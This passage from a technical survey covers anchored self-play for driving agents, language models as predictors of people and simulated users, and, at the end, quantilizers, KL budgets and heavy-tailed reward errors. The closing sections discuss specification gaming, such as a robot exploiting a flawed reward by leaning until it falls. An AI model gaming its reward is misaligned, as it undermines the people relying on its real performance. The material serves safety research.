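where L_PPO is the ordinary loss of the PPO algorithm, o is what one road user observes, and E is the average over the observations that come up while the agents are driving. The agent therefore pays the penalty in situations it has got itself into, including many that no recorded driver faced. A clone's loss covers only recorded situations, which is why its errors compound. The anchor may give poor advice in a strange situation, but the penalty is small enough for the reward to outweigh it.

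Training ran for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card. GIGAFLOW's full run used about 50 times as many steps.

Self-play also used human data beyond the 30-minute anchor, taking its maps, starting positions and destinations from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes. This information is cheaper to collect than good demonstrations, but the results depended heavily on how much of it was used. With the 30-minute anchor, the rate of at-fault collisions was 14% when self-play used only ten scenes and 0.7% when it used 50,000.

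### Collisions with recorded traffic

The main test again placed one controlled car among replayed traffic, in 10,000 new scenes. Replayed cars can't brake for the controlled car, so some hit it from behind. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore count a collision as the agent's fault only if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving toward it. A trip counts as completed if the agent reached its destination without leaving the road or colliding with anything.

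| Agent | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Completed trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
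| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART | 52 days (all scenes) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Half an hour of driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data brought no clear further reduction. SMART did worse on this measure with 2,500 times as much. (Its low share of completed trips is less telling, since SMART predicts movements without being told a destination.)

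The anchor also had drawbacks. Agents with an anchor left the road about twice as often, so the 30-minute anchor hardly changed the share of completed trips. Collisions that were not the agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3% with the 30-minute anchor and to 2.5% with the 10-minute one, probably because slower cars spend longer in the path of traffic that can't brake for them. Real drivers would usually brake, so this increase may be smaller on a real road.

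Agents trained directly among replayed cars did even better in this test, with at-fault rates of 0.2% to 0.3%. But among copies of themselves, their crash rate was 0.8% to 1.2%, compared with about 0.2% for the anchored self-play agents. Like the best responses to clones in Diplomacy, they had probably adapted too closely to one kind of partner. A low collision rate among replayed cars is therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope with cars that respond to it.

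It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from human conventions and how much from driving more slowly. The anchor reduced the agent's average distance from the recorded driver from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the route and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres sideways, so most of the original error was in pace. A penalty for hard acceleration, like the one in GIGAFLOW, might correct part of that with no human data, but Cornelisse and colleagues did not compare their agents with ones trained with such a penalty. The anchor's clearest advantage is that it replaces the work of designing the reward.

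*TerraZero* (2026), a paper on self-play without demonstrations, raises another objection, that an anchor ties the agent to recorded behaviour and keeps it from exploring freely. The results with the 30-minute clone suggest that a weak penalty leaves plenty of freedom. The clone completed only 37% of trips by itself, while the agent anchored to it completed 97%. The objection may still apply where people seldom make the best response.

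### Hard scenes and severe crashes

Many test scenes involve little interaction, so Cornelisse and colleagues also picked the 200 in which the Waymo car's path crossed others most often. They ran each scene ten times with replayed traffic and ten times with cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe gap from the car ahead. These cars react to the agent, though not quite as people would. The table gives at-fault collisions, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points.

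| Agent | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Anchor, 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Anchor, 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Anchor, 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Anchor, 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| SMART, 52 days | 2.7% | – |

In the scenes where coordination was hardest, anchored agents with at least 30 minutes of data had at-fault rates of 2.1% to 2.8% in replayed traffic, three to four times their rates in ordinary scenes. SMART's rate was about the same as theirs, so it was no longer at a disadvantage on this measure. The anchor's benefit was also smaller in traffic that reacts, and with three hours of data it was well within the margin of error.

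The anchor had its largest effect on the severity of crashes. The researchers measured severity by Δv, the change in the agent's velocity at impact, which Waymo also uses in its safety reports. It is

Δv = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) · 1.1 · v

where m₁ is the agent's mass, m₂ is the other road user's mass, v is the speed at which they are closing, and 1.1 allows for a slight rebound. For two cars of equal mass, a Δv of 15 mph takes a closing speed of about 44 km/h. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above this threshold.

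| At-fault collisions in the 10,000 scenes | Without the anchor | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 213 | 62 |
| Average Δv | 2.1 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| Largest Δv | 14.8 m/s | 7.4 m/s |
| Share above 5 mph | 61.6% | 56.9% |
| Share above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |

Minor bumps made up about the same share of crashes in both groups, but severe crashes almost disappeared with the anchor. The shares correspond to about 50 severe crashes without the anchor and about one with it. One crash is too few for a precise estimate, so the true share with the anchor could easily be several times higher than the observed 2%, but even 10% would be less than half the share without it.

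The anchor is very unlikely to have learned this from examples of crashes. Half an hour of driving at 40 km/h covers 20 km, and the Waymo cars' paths in all 500,000 scenes add up to only about 50,000 km. At the average US rate, the chance of a police-reported crash over that distance is about one in seventeen. The agent more likely has fewer severe crashes because it copies ordinary driving habits. Cornelisse and colleagues observed that the anchored agents kept longer following distances, cut in less and yielded at junctions.

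Δv measures how much a collision changes the velocity of the agent's own vehicle, so it reflects almost nothing about harm to people outside. By the formula, a 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h has a Δv of only 0.7 m/s (1.5 mph). The fall in severe crashes is therefore evidence only about collisions with other vehicles.

### Why the most realistic model was not the safest

Waymo's realism score measures how probable the recorded speeds, accelerations, distances and positions in a scene are, given 32 simulations of that scene. Self-play without an anchor scored 0.680, the anchored agents 0.725 and SMART 0.755. However, SMART had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the agent with the 30-minute anchor.

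Collisions are rare and are only one part of the score, so a model that drives just like a person 99% of the time and then fails to brake can score very well. Prediction accuracy in chess and loss in *Overcooked* were poor guides for the same reason.

The score also treats the recording as the correct answer. Chang and colleagues show a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and their agent drove straight on. The agent stayed on the road but got a low score for its position on the map. Sensor errors sometimes make recorded cars appear to collide or leave the road, and the score then favours agents that do the same. These errors are common in the dataset. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the recorded drivers' actions in their simulator, more than 12% of the cars went off the road, but their anchored agents went off the road only 2% to 4% of the time.

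A third reason is that SMART learns to predict people's movements using a cross-entropy loss, which doesn't penalise a crash more than any other wrong prediction. Self-play agents lose reward every time they crash, and they have billions of steps to learn what leads to crashes. When SMART controlled all the cars in a scene, 6.1% collided, compared with 0.2% for self-play agents trained with 30 minutes of human data.

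Realism is still useful up to a point. The anchor both raised the realism score and reduced at-fault collisions, presumably because an agent that drives at a normal speed and keeps normal distances fits better among recorded drivers. Beyond that point, an agent can become more realistic by copying errors or details that have nothing to do with safety.

### Testing for rare events

The collision rates above don't predict crash rates on real roads. The 10,000 test scenes contain at most 25 hours of driving, or about 1,000 km at 40 km/h. Even one severe crash in that distance would be a very bad record for a human driver. Many of the simulated crashes happen only because the replayed cars don't react, so the rates are better for comparing methods than for estimating danger.

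Replayed traffic can also make an agent look better than it is. A sudden lane change that would make a person brake or swerve has no effect on a replayed car, so the test records a problem only if the two cars collide. Chang and colleagues rated 38 driving programs in both replayed traffic and traffic made up of their own reacting agents. The ratings differed, especially for collisions, which shows that the choice of traffic matters. The researchers also take the difference as a sign that their traffic is more realistic, but they would need results from real roads to know which ratings are right.

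Road testing is slow because crashes are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes no more often than once in 829,000 km, a developer would have to drive it about 2.5 million km without a crash. Researchers therefore create dangerous situations. The CARLA benchmark includes scripted events based on a US government list of situations that lead to crashes, such as a pedestrian running into the road. However, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that 20% of their policy's recorded faults in CARLA came from pedestrians and cyclists who darted out and did not react to a car trying to avoid them. They argue that a policy could prevent these collisions only by overfitting to the script.

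Developers can also add rare behaviour to training. In GIGAFLOW, up to 5% of the cars at times cannot detect other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random. The cars around them get no information about which ones these are. The program also discards about 80% of its experience, keeping the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected, because uneventful driving would otherwise take up most of the training.

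Cornelisse and colleagues propose similar additions to their own method, because their agents seldom meet a difficult situation in nine-second scenes. They suggest giving the agent more practice on scenes that are still hard for it, including some drivers that can't see others, and ending training among cars that don't react. They also note that there is no agreed standard for which collisions a good driver should be able to avoid. They cite one recent approach, which reconstructs fatal crashes and compares an automated system with a model of how a human driver would have responded.

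All these agents have so far driven only in simulation, and most receive the exact positions of nearby road users. A real car has to work these out from imperfect sensors, and a parked van may hide a child completely. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead trains agents in self-play on simulated camera images. Sisask and colleagues say that their policy still collides and leaves the road too often, and that they will have to add hidden objects and sensor errors to its training before using it in a real car, as they plan to do.

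## Language models as predictors of people and as simulated users

The human models in driving and the board games were built from records of people doing the same task. Most of what people do with an AI assistant has no such record, but people have written about nearly all of it. A language model learns a good deal about how people behave by learning to predict the next word in a vast body of text. For example, GPT-3.5 predicted chess players' moves better than Maia did.

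The simplest way to model a person with a language model is to prompt it with a description of the person and their situation and ask it to reply as they would. Researchers can also read the probability the model assigns to each choice instead of having it write a reply. If "accept" gets 0.54, "reject" gets 0.36 and other words get the remaining 0.10, the predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54/0.90, or 60%. Another option is to fine-tune the model by continuing its training on recorded human behaviour, which is behavioural cloning that starts from a language model.

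### Base models and aligned models

To build a chat assistant, developers first train a base model, which only predicts text. They then post-train it into an aligned model, usually by showing it good answers and rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Most researchers who simulate people use aligned models, because these follow instructions.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested which kind predicts people better. They took 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and an aligned model from the same developer, and 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

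- In bargaining, two players divide a sum that loses value every round.
- In persuasion, a buyer decides in each of 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who alone knows if the product is good.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave for another trader.
- In repeated matrix games, two players make ten rounds of simple choices, such as whether to cooperate or defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

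Participants always played with a language model, though nobody told them this for certain. To test how well a model predicted people, the researchers gave it the rules and the game so far at each decision and read its probabilities for the available choices. They compared models in pairs, and the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices won. They left out comparisons where either model put less than 80% of its probability on the available choices, or where both predicted people poorly. They also tested the models on matrix games played once and on choices between two lotteries.

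| Task | Wins, base to aligned | First round only | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 to 4 | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 to 4 | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |
| Negotiation | 25 to 1 | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 to 13 | – | – |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 to 57 | – | – |
| Lotteries | 28 to 62 | – | – |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the four repeated games. Their typical lead in correlation was large in negotiation (0.35 to 0.43, depending on model size) but small in matrix games (0.04 to 0.11). The reported p-value, below 10⁻⁴⁰, overstates the certainty somewhat because it treats the comparisons as independent, when all the pairs predicted the same people and 97 of the comparisons involved one family of models, Qwen. Still, base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

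The pattern reversed when there was no history of play. Aligned models did better in all 12 types of one-shot game and in the lotteries. They also did better in more of the first-round comparisons in the repeated games, although only the bargaining result is clearly not due to chance.

### Does alignment teach approval instead of behaviour?

Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that alignment teaches a model what people approve of, which often differs from what they do. People bluff and retaliate, but raters seldom reward a model for doing so. In the standard theory, post-training uses the same formula as the one for anchored agents, with the base model as the anchor and the raters' approval as the reward.

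Suppose a base model predicts that people will accept a stingy offer 50% of the time, haggle 30% and refuse out of spite 20%. If raters give accepting and haggling a reward of 1 and spiteful refusal a reward of 0, and λ is 0.5, the aligned model gives spiteful refusal a probability of only 3%. That may be good for an assistant's own conduct, but it makes the model worse at predicting how people respond to stingy offers.

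The controls rule out prompt format and wording as explanations for the base models' advantage. Base models still won about 5 to 1 when both models in a pair received the same plain text, and again when both received the aligned model's chat format. They also won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation across ten versions of the prompt, including ones that asked for a prediction of a human player or described the player as selfish or emotional. A general loss of ability in the aligned models doesn't fit the results either, since they did better than base models on the one-shot tasks.

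The evidence for approval itself is less direct, because nobody in the study rated how acceptable the different moves were. In the one-shot games, aligned models' predictions correlated more strongly with the equilibrium (0.41 on average) than base models' predictions did (0.28). People's choices also followed the equilibrium fairly well (0.62). But an equilibrium is a standard of rational play, which can conflict with what people approve of. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, which raters are unlikely to regard as the nicer choice. The aligned models may have learned to give textbook answers as well as, or instead of, socially approved ones.

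Base models may also simply be better at continuing a pattern. From the second round on, the prompt usually includes the person's earlier choices, and people tend to repeat themselves. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from using those earlier choices or from modelling the opponent. One test would be to hide the person's past choices while still showing the opponent's.

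*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) extends the comparison to Psych-201, a collection of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. The records cover whole experimental sessions, so they too contain a lot of history. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tunes base models rather than aligned ones, citing evidence that post-training makes models fit human behaviour less well across model families, sizes and training objectives.

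A developer could use an aligned model to choose the agent's actions and a base model to predict its partner's. Diplodocus makes a similar separation, using one λ for itself and different values for the people it plays with.

### Centaur: one model for 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on a much wider range of behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-101, puts 160 psychology experiments into plain text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The experiments include tests of gambling, memory, learning and planning. To make their model, Centaur, the researchers started with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these added parameters to predict only the words that recorded people's choices.

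Centaur was tested on a held-out tenth of the participants. Its average loss on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, while the others assigned 56% to 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

Binz and colleagues then tried experiments that differed more and more from the training data.

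| New experiment | Centaur's loss | Llama's loss | Specialised model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar planning task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, based on a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur did best each time, but its last result may be slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability. The real admission test has five answers per question. If the experiment did too, equal probabilities would have produced a loss of 1.61, slightly lower than Centaur's.

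### What the critics tested

A model can predict people well just from their tendency to repeat themselves. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in people's past choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even when the prompt didn't describe the task, but without the choice history, it did worse than them on other tasks.

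Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. When the prompt contained only the sequence of choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the tasks. It beat those models on all four tasks when Liu and Ding removed only the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". They conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions.

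The "J" test is weak evidence for that conclusion. The rest of the prompt still showed a person who was not following the order, so a good predictor of that person should have ignored it too. The test with only choices is stronger evidence, because it shows that a model can beat the specialised models without knowing the task. Centaur still predicted better with the original prompts in every comparison, so it was making some use of the task description.

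*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Centaur can also act like a person when given only its own earlier choices. Predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones is much easier. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once, after the better machine has become the worse one. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulated player who follows it will never switch.

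Centaur had a milder version of this problem. In such a task, it was better than Llama at predicting the choices of a simple learning program (not of people), but it adapted less well than Llama when it played by itself, and in some runs it never switched. In another gambling task, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but it did not show this effect in its own play. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it made far more errors than people.

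Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on its own choices in the same gambling task and found that it scored about as well as people (54.1 points compared with 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Both results can be right, because two players can earn the same total while spreading their exploration differently over the game. Centaur may work well for an agent that predicts a real partner's next choice, because the agent always has that partner's real history. A simulated training partner has to continue from its own earlier choices, so its mistakes can build up, as they do in driving models trained to imitate people.

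Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist, and his colleagues tested Centaur for behaviour that no person could produce. According to Cathleen O'Grady's story in *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, when people commonly manage about seven, and gave reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Bowers and colleagues, also argues that successful prediction explains nothing about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar argument, calling Centaur a step toward a model of behaviour without cognition. This is a serious objection to a psychological theory, but it matters less for an agent, which mainly needs accurate predictions. Centaur's superhuman recall is a bigger problem, because an agent that relied on it might expect its partner to remember everything it had told them.

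*Not Even Wrong* also argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people had produced it. As evidence against this, Binz has pointed to an experiment in which Centaur predicted human players' strategies with 64% accuracy but was only 35% accurate for artificial players with matched statistics. Human observers had shown the same difference. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this means Centaur has picked up on things important for human cognition. However, the experiment did not test how much Centaur relies on past choices, and a version trained on artificial players might well predict them. Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, reports that Centaur's developers did not respond to its questions about Liu and Ding's tests before publication.

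Binz proposed trying out experiments on Centaur before running them with people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) does something close to this. Centaur simulated 25 participants in each of 50 experiments, and the researchers tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with real people. They report that such theories can generalise to humans. A simulator can therefore help suggest ideas even if its behaviour is not fully human, as long as researchers then check those ideas with people.

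### Simulated users

Developers of AI assistants also need stand-ins for people, and they usually get them by prompting another assistant to play the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) argues that this produces the wrong behaviour, because post-training has taught the model to be clear, thorough and agreeable. Real users make little effort, leave things out and reveal what they want bit by bit.

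UserLM-8b is a model trained on the users' side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. It receives a one-line summary of what the user wants, writes the user's messages and determines when the conversation ends. It predicted users' messages better when training started from a base model than from an aligned one.

| | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o playing a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 94% | 95% | 74% |
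| A detector's average confidence that a person wrote the message | 90% | 80% | 3% |
| Stayed in the user's role when the assistant asked for the answer | – | 94% | 39% |
| Kept to the original goal when the assistant suggested another | – | 95% | 71% |

When simulating users, GPT-4o's smaller version stayed in role 80% of the time, twice as often as GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o is the better assistant.

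Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with maths and programming problems. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of itself played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but no real people attempted these tasks. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop reflects real users' habits and how much reflects UserLM-8b's own errors, such as adding demands that were not in the original task, which it did in 44% of conversations.

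*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. The people played the customers in the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns and GPT-4o in 1%. People were polite in 15% of their turns and GPT-4o in 49%. Simulators typically gave all their details at once, and when something went wrong they calmly tried another approach where a real customer might complain.

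Such customers are easier to serve, as the agent succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators and 63.6% with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also describes simulated users as unreliable proxies for people in τ-bench. Simulators also judge the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 rated its replies as far more human-like than people did.

In this comparison, UserLM-8b scored 62 out of 100 on an overall index of similarity to people, below GPT-4o's 71 and the best simulator's 76. Groups of people scored 93 when compared with one another. UserLM-8b sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Agents succeeded less often with UserLM-8b and other specialised simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' difficulty following complicated instructions. This makes it more likely that UserLM-8b's errors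 caused part of GPT-4o's drop in the earlier test. It is also hard to fix an ordinary simulator by telling it what it does wrong. In a small trial, a prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviours more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human customers were also role-playing and had no flight or refund of their own at stake, so real customers may be even less patient.

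### When the assistants met people

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user to train an assistant. Ordinary post-training rewards an assistant for each reply separately, so it tends to guess what the user wants instead of asking. CollabLLM simulates the next few turns after each candidate reply, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations, where each score combines task success and engagement, minus a penalty for length. This reward is the Q(a) of the earlier sections, with a prompted language model as the human model.

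In a study of 201 people writing short documents, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. In a separate test, training raised the share of ambiguous questions on which the assistant asked for clarification from 16% to 53%, but lowered the share of clear questions it answered directly from 90% to 72%. Some people complained that it asked for information they had already given.

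CollabLLM shows that a role-playing model can be useful for training assistants, but its comparison changed several things at once, including the reward. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) kept the reward and the starting assistant fixed and changed only the simulated user. Some assistants trained with a model prompted to play the user, in some cases with added realism such as personas ("be impatient"). Another trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, much like UserLM. In the human study, 283 people compared two assistants' replies side by side while working on a piece of writing.

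| Simulated user in training | Wins over the untrained assistant, judged by people | Wins over it on recorded user requests | Score with its own training partner | Score with a new fine-tuned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 50.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-play with real opening messages | – | 59.9% | 86.8 | 74.7 |
| Role-play with personas | – | 61.3% | 83.8 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 58.1% | 68.4% | 82.5 | 82.8 |

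In tests with people, training with the basic role-player produced no measurable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the untrained one 58% of the time, a modest but significant gain. Scores with the training partner ranked the assistants incorrectly, because an easy partner makes any assistant look good. The ranking was correct when the assistants were scored with the new partner, which the researchers had trained on conversations from a different period. This partner served the same purpose as the second clone in Carroll and colleagues' *Overcooked* tests.

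Using a larger model to role-play the user did not significantly improve the assistant, but training with the largest fine-tuned user model produced a clearly better assistant than training with the smaller ones. Realistic users helped most in creative writing and gave no advantage in maths and programming, where the correctness of an answer does not depend on the user.

Suh and colleagues' result seems to conflict with UserLM-8b's poor score in τ-bench because the tasks differ. The simulated customer in τ-bench must follow a detailed script, which models trained on casual chat do badly. An assistant in training benefits from a simulated user that is vague and changes direction, even if it would follow a script badly.

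### The average person and the spread of people

Simulated people often match the average of real people but vary too little. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona". In its example, a model playing a number-guessing game reproduced people's most common answers, 33, 50 and 66, but gave other numbers much less often than people did. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study in which simulated twins of real people varied less than those people did on 154 of 164 measures.

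Adding more detailed descriptions or more simulated people doesn't make a simulated population as varied as a real one. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found that simulated populations formed a few clusters near the centre of the human distribution and left the extremes empty, however many personas the researchers supplied. Fine-tuning is not always enough either. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's answers varied less than people's on 92% of outcomes, typically with about half the standard deviation.

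Halving the spread of answers makes rare behaviour much rarer. If people's answers followed a bell curve, about one person in 22 would be more than two standard deviations from the average. In a simulation with the same average and half the spread, only about one in 16,000 would be that far from the average.

Some models fine-tuned on human behaviour reproduce its variety better. Centaur's scores in the gambling task varied almost exactly as much as people's, with a standard deviation of 2.89 compared with 2.90. In a planning task, some of its runs repeated choices that had been rewarded and others planned ahead, and people differ in the same way. UserLM-8b's opening messages were as varied as those of real users. But these are only a few measures on particular tasks, and Namazova and colleagues' results show that a model can produce a realistic spread of scores while behaving unrealistically.

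Part of the missing variety comes from how researchers use the models. Best guesses about individuals always vary less than the individuals' actual answers, because they leave out whatever the descriptions of those people can't predict. If well-calibrated guesses correlate with people's answers at only 0.2, about the limit in the study of simulated twins, they should have a fifth of the spread of the real answers. A simulator that always gives its best guess is predicting individuals as it should, but its guesses together represent the population very poorly. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* therefore recommends predicting the whole distribution of answers first and then assigning them to simulated individuals. This can restore the extreme answers only if the model gives them roughly the right probability.

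## What staying close to human behaviour guarantees about an agent's own extreme actions

Staying close to human behaviour can help an agent avoid actions so harmful that people almost never take them, but it does not always guarantee that the agent will avoid them. In one experiment, an anchor policy learned from half an hour of ordinary driving nearly eliminated severe crashes between simulated vehicles. Any guarantee depends on how designers measure closeness and on whether the anchor policy accurately reflects what people would never do.

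### Quantilizers

The clearest guarantee comes from quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to agents that always choose the highest-valued action. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by estimated value, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

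In the example from the introduction, people took three actions 70%, 29% and 1% of the time, for rewards of 1, 0 and 3. With q = 0.1, the agent keeps the third action's 1% and fills the remaining 9% with the first action. It therefore takes the third action 10% of the time and the first 90%, for an average reward of 1.2, compared with 0.73 for people. With q = 0.01, only the third action is left, so the agent always takes it.

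Keeping a fraction q of the distribution means dividing the surviving probabilities by q, so for every action

π(a) ≤ τ(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm that the agent's estimate of value leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ τ(a)·c(a)

With q = 0.01, the agent's expected hidden harm is at most 100 times that of an agent that simply copies people. If people commit an act one time in a million, the agent commits it at most one time in 10,000, however highly it values the act.

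*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains why no other method has a better guarantee of this kind than the quantilizer. If a method makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in human behaviour, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the bound would then fail. Among methods that respect this cap, the quantilizer gets the most reward because it gives the best-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

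The guarantee depends on the assumption that hidden harm is never negative. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10. The average hidden harm is zero, but a quantilizer that happens to keep only the harmful half does harm of 10 every time. Carey shows that the guarantee disappears if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large.

The designer also needs to know how often people take the harmful action. If it never appears in 10,000 recorded decisions, the designer can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about three in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that probability to 3%. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, asks where trusted distributions would come from. It also warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows,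 until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the ordinary agent on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

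### What a KL budget allows

Most of the agents in earlier sections use KL divergence instead of a cap on each action. Suppose designers limit KL(π‖τ) to a budget of B nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Sort all actions into two groups, disasters and everything else, and let ε be the probability of a disaster under the anchor policy and p its probability under the agent's policy. Merging actions into groups can't increase KL divergence, so

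p·log(p/ε) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ B

An agent can reach this limit by making disasters more likely and otherwise behaving just like the anchor. The table shows how much the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster can rise.

| Limit on the agent | Highest probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 9.5% |
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% |
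| No action more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |

The last row is the quantilizer with q = 0.01. Its KL divergence can reach log 100, or 4.6 nats, which by that measure puts it much further from people than an agent with a budget of 1 nat. But KL divergence averages log(π/τ) over what the agent does, so an agent with a 1-nat budget can act normally nine times in ten and use the whole budget on an act that becomes 95,000 times as likely. The quantilizer makes everything it keeps 100 times as likely. To hold the probability of disaster to one in 10,000, the KL budget would have to be about 0.00036 nats, and the agent could then shift at most 1.3% of its probability from one action to another.

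If the reward is bounded, a penalty with a fixed λ limits how much more likely any action can become than under the anchor policy τ. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, restates the best policy as τ(a)·exp((Q(a) − c)/λ), where c is a constant no smaller than the lowest value of Q. If the values of Q span a range R, no action becomes more than exp(R/λ) times as likely. For Hanabi's 25 points, that factor is 12 at λ = 10 but 72 billion at λ = 1. In Zhang's method, the anchor is a recent version of the agent, so the cap limits only how far training moves from that version, and the increases can compound as the anchor changes.

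The opposite order, KL(τ‖π), offers much less protection. Under a budget of B nats, the agent can assign a probability of up to 1 − exp(−B) to an action that people never take, which is 63% for 1 nat. The driving agents used a penalty of this kind, so a mathematical limit on rare actions can't explain why they had so few severe crashes.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

These limits describe the worst case. Whether an agent uses its budget on a harmful act depends on how much reward it expects from the act, and learned rewards contain errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of an action and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t grows.

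They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the anchor policy, an agent can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To do this, it gives actions with rewards above t a total probability of C/t, which raises the average reward by at least about C. The KL divergence is roughly

(C/t) · log(1/probability that the anchor's reward exceeds t)

When the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks toward zero.

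| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding it under the agent | KL divergence if the anchor's tail is 1/t³ | KL divergence if the anchor's tail is e⁻ᵗ |
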